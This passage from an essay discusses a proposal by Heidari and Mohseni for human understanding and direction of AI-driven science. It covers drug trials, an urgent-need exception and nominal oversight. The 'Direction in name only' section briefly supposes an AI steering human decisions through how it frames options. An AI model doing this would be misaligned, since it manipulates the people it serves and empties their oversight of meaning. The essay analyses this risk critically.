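Heidari and Mohseni reply that their test applies only to what science records as understood and doesn't restrict what doctors may use. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete explanation of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. If a clinical trial shows that an AI-found drug works, patients can have it while scientists study the mechanism. Trials often take years anyway, and people can work out part of the explanation in that time.

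This doesn't help with research before the trial, which human interpretation may really slow down. For such cases they propose an urgent-need track that lets scientists temporarily set aside the understanding condition. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must decide democratically, scientists must disclose the decision, and the results must get priority for later explanation. People would still direct the research. But in an epidemic, a democratic decision could take weeks, so a government would have to agree on the conditions beforehand. "Exceptional" is also hard to apply, because many diseases kill 10,000 people every year.

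Heidari and Mohseni concede that some cost remains, since money spent explaining a drug that already works can't pay for finding another. The case for waiting is weak when a trial can show that a treatment works and doctors can stop using it if it causes harm. It is stronger for something people can't easily withdraw, such as genetically altered mosquitoes released into the wild.

### Direction in name only

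If AI is better at every task, the person in charge may be unable to follow the work and may approve whatever the AI recommends. Heidari and Mohseni's safeguards only partly prevent this. A researcher can repeat reasons that the AI gave her, and she can have the authority to reject its proposals without ever using that authority. Approving every proposal would not prove that she was careless, because a very good AI would seldom make one that deserved rejection. Her institute could test whether she is checking them by occasionally including an unsuitable proposal among the real ones.

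People can give some kinds of direction without expertise. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still decide whether she prefers a longer life or fewer side effects. The board of the coffee-machine firm can decide to value long-term customers without understanding an agent's statistics. But both need someone to tell them honestly what each option involves. If only the AI system can do that, it can steer the decision by how it describes the options. Human direction therefore depends on some people understanding the work, even if those who decide don't.

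Human direction also depends on power. Later in September OpenAI set up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and publicise new results, and Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, joined it. The company said the group would not advise it on the pace of its internal progress in mathematics. The group's members could therefore understand every proof OpenAI publishes and still have no say in how fast it produces new ones. Heidari and Mohseni address their recommendations to the scientific community but admit that following them isn't enough, because AI companies aren't bound by its norms in the same way.
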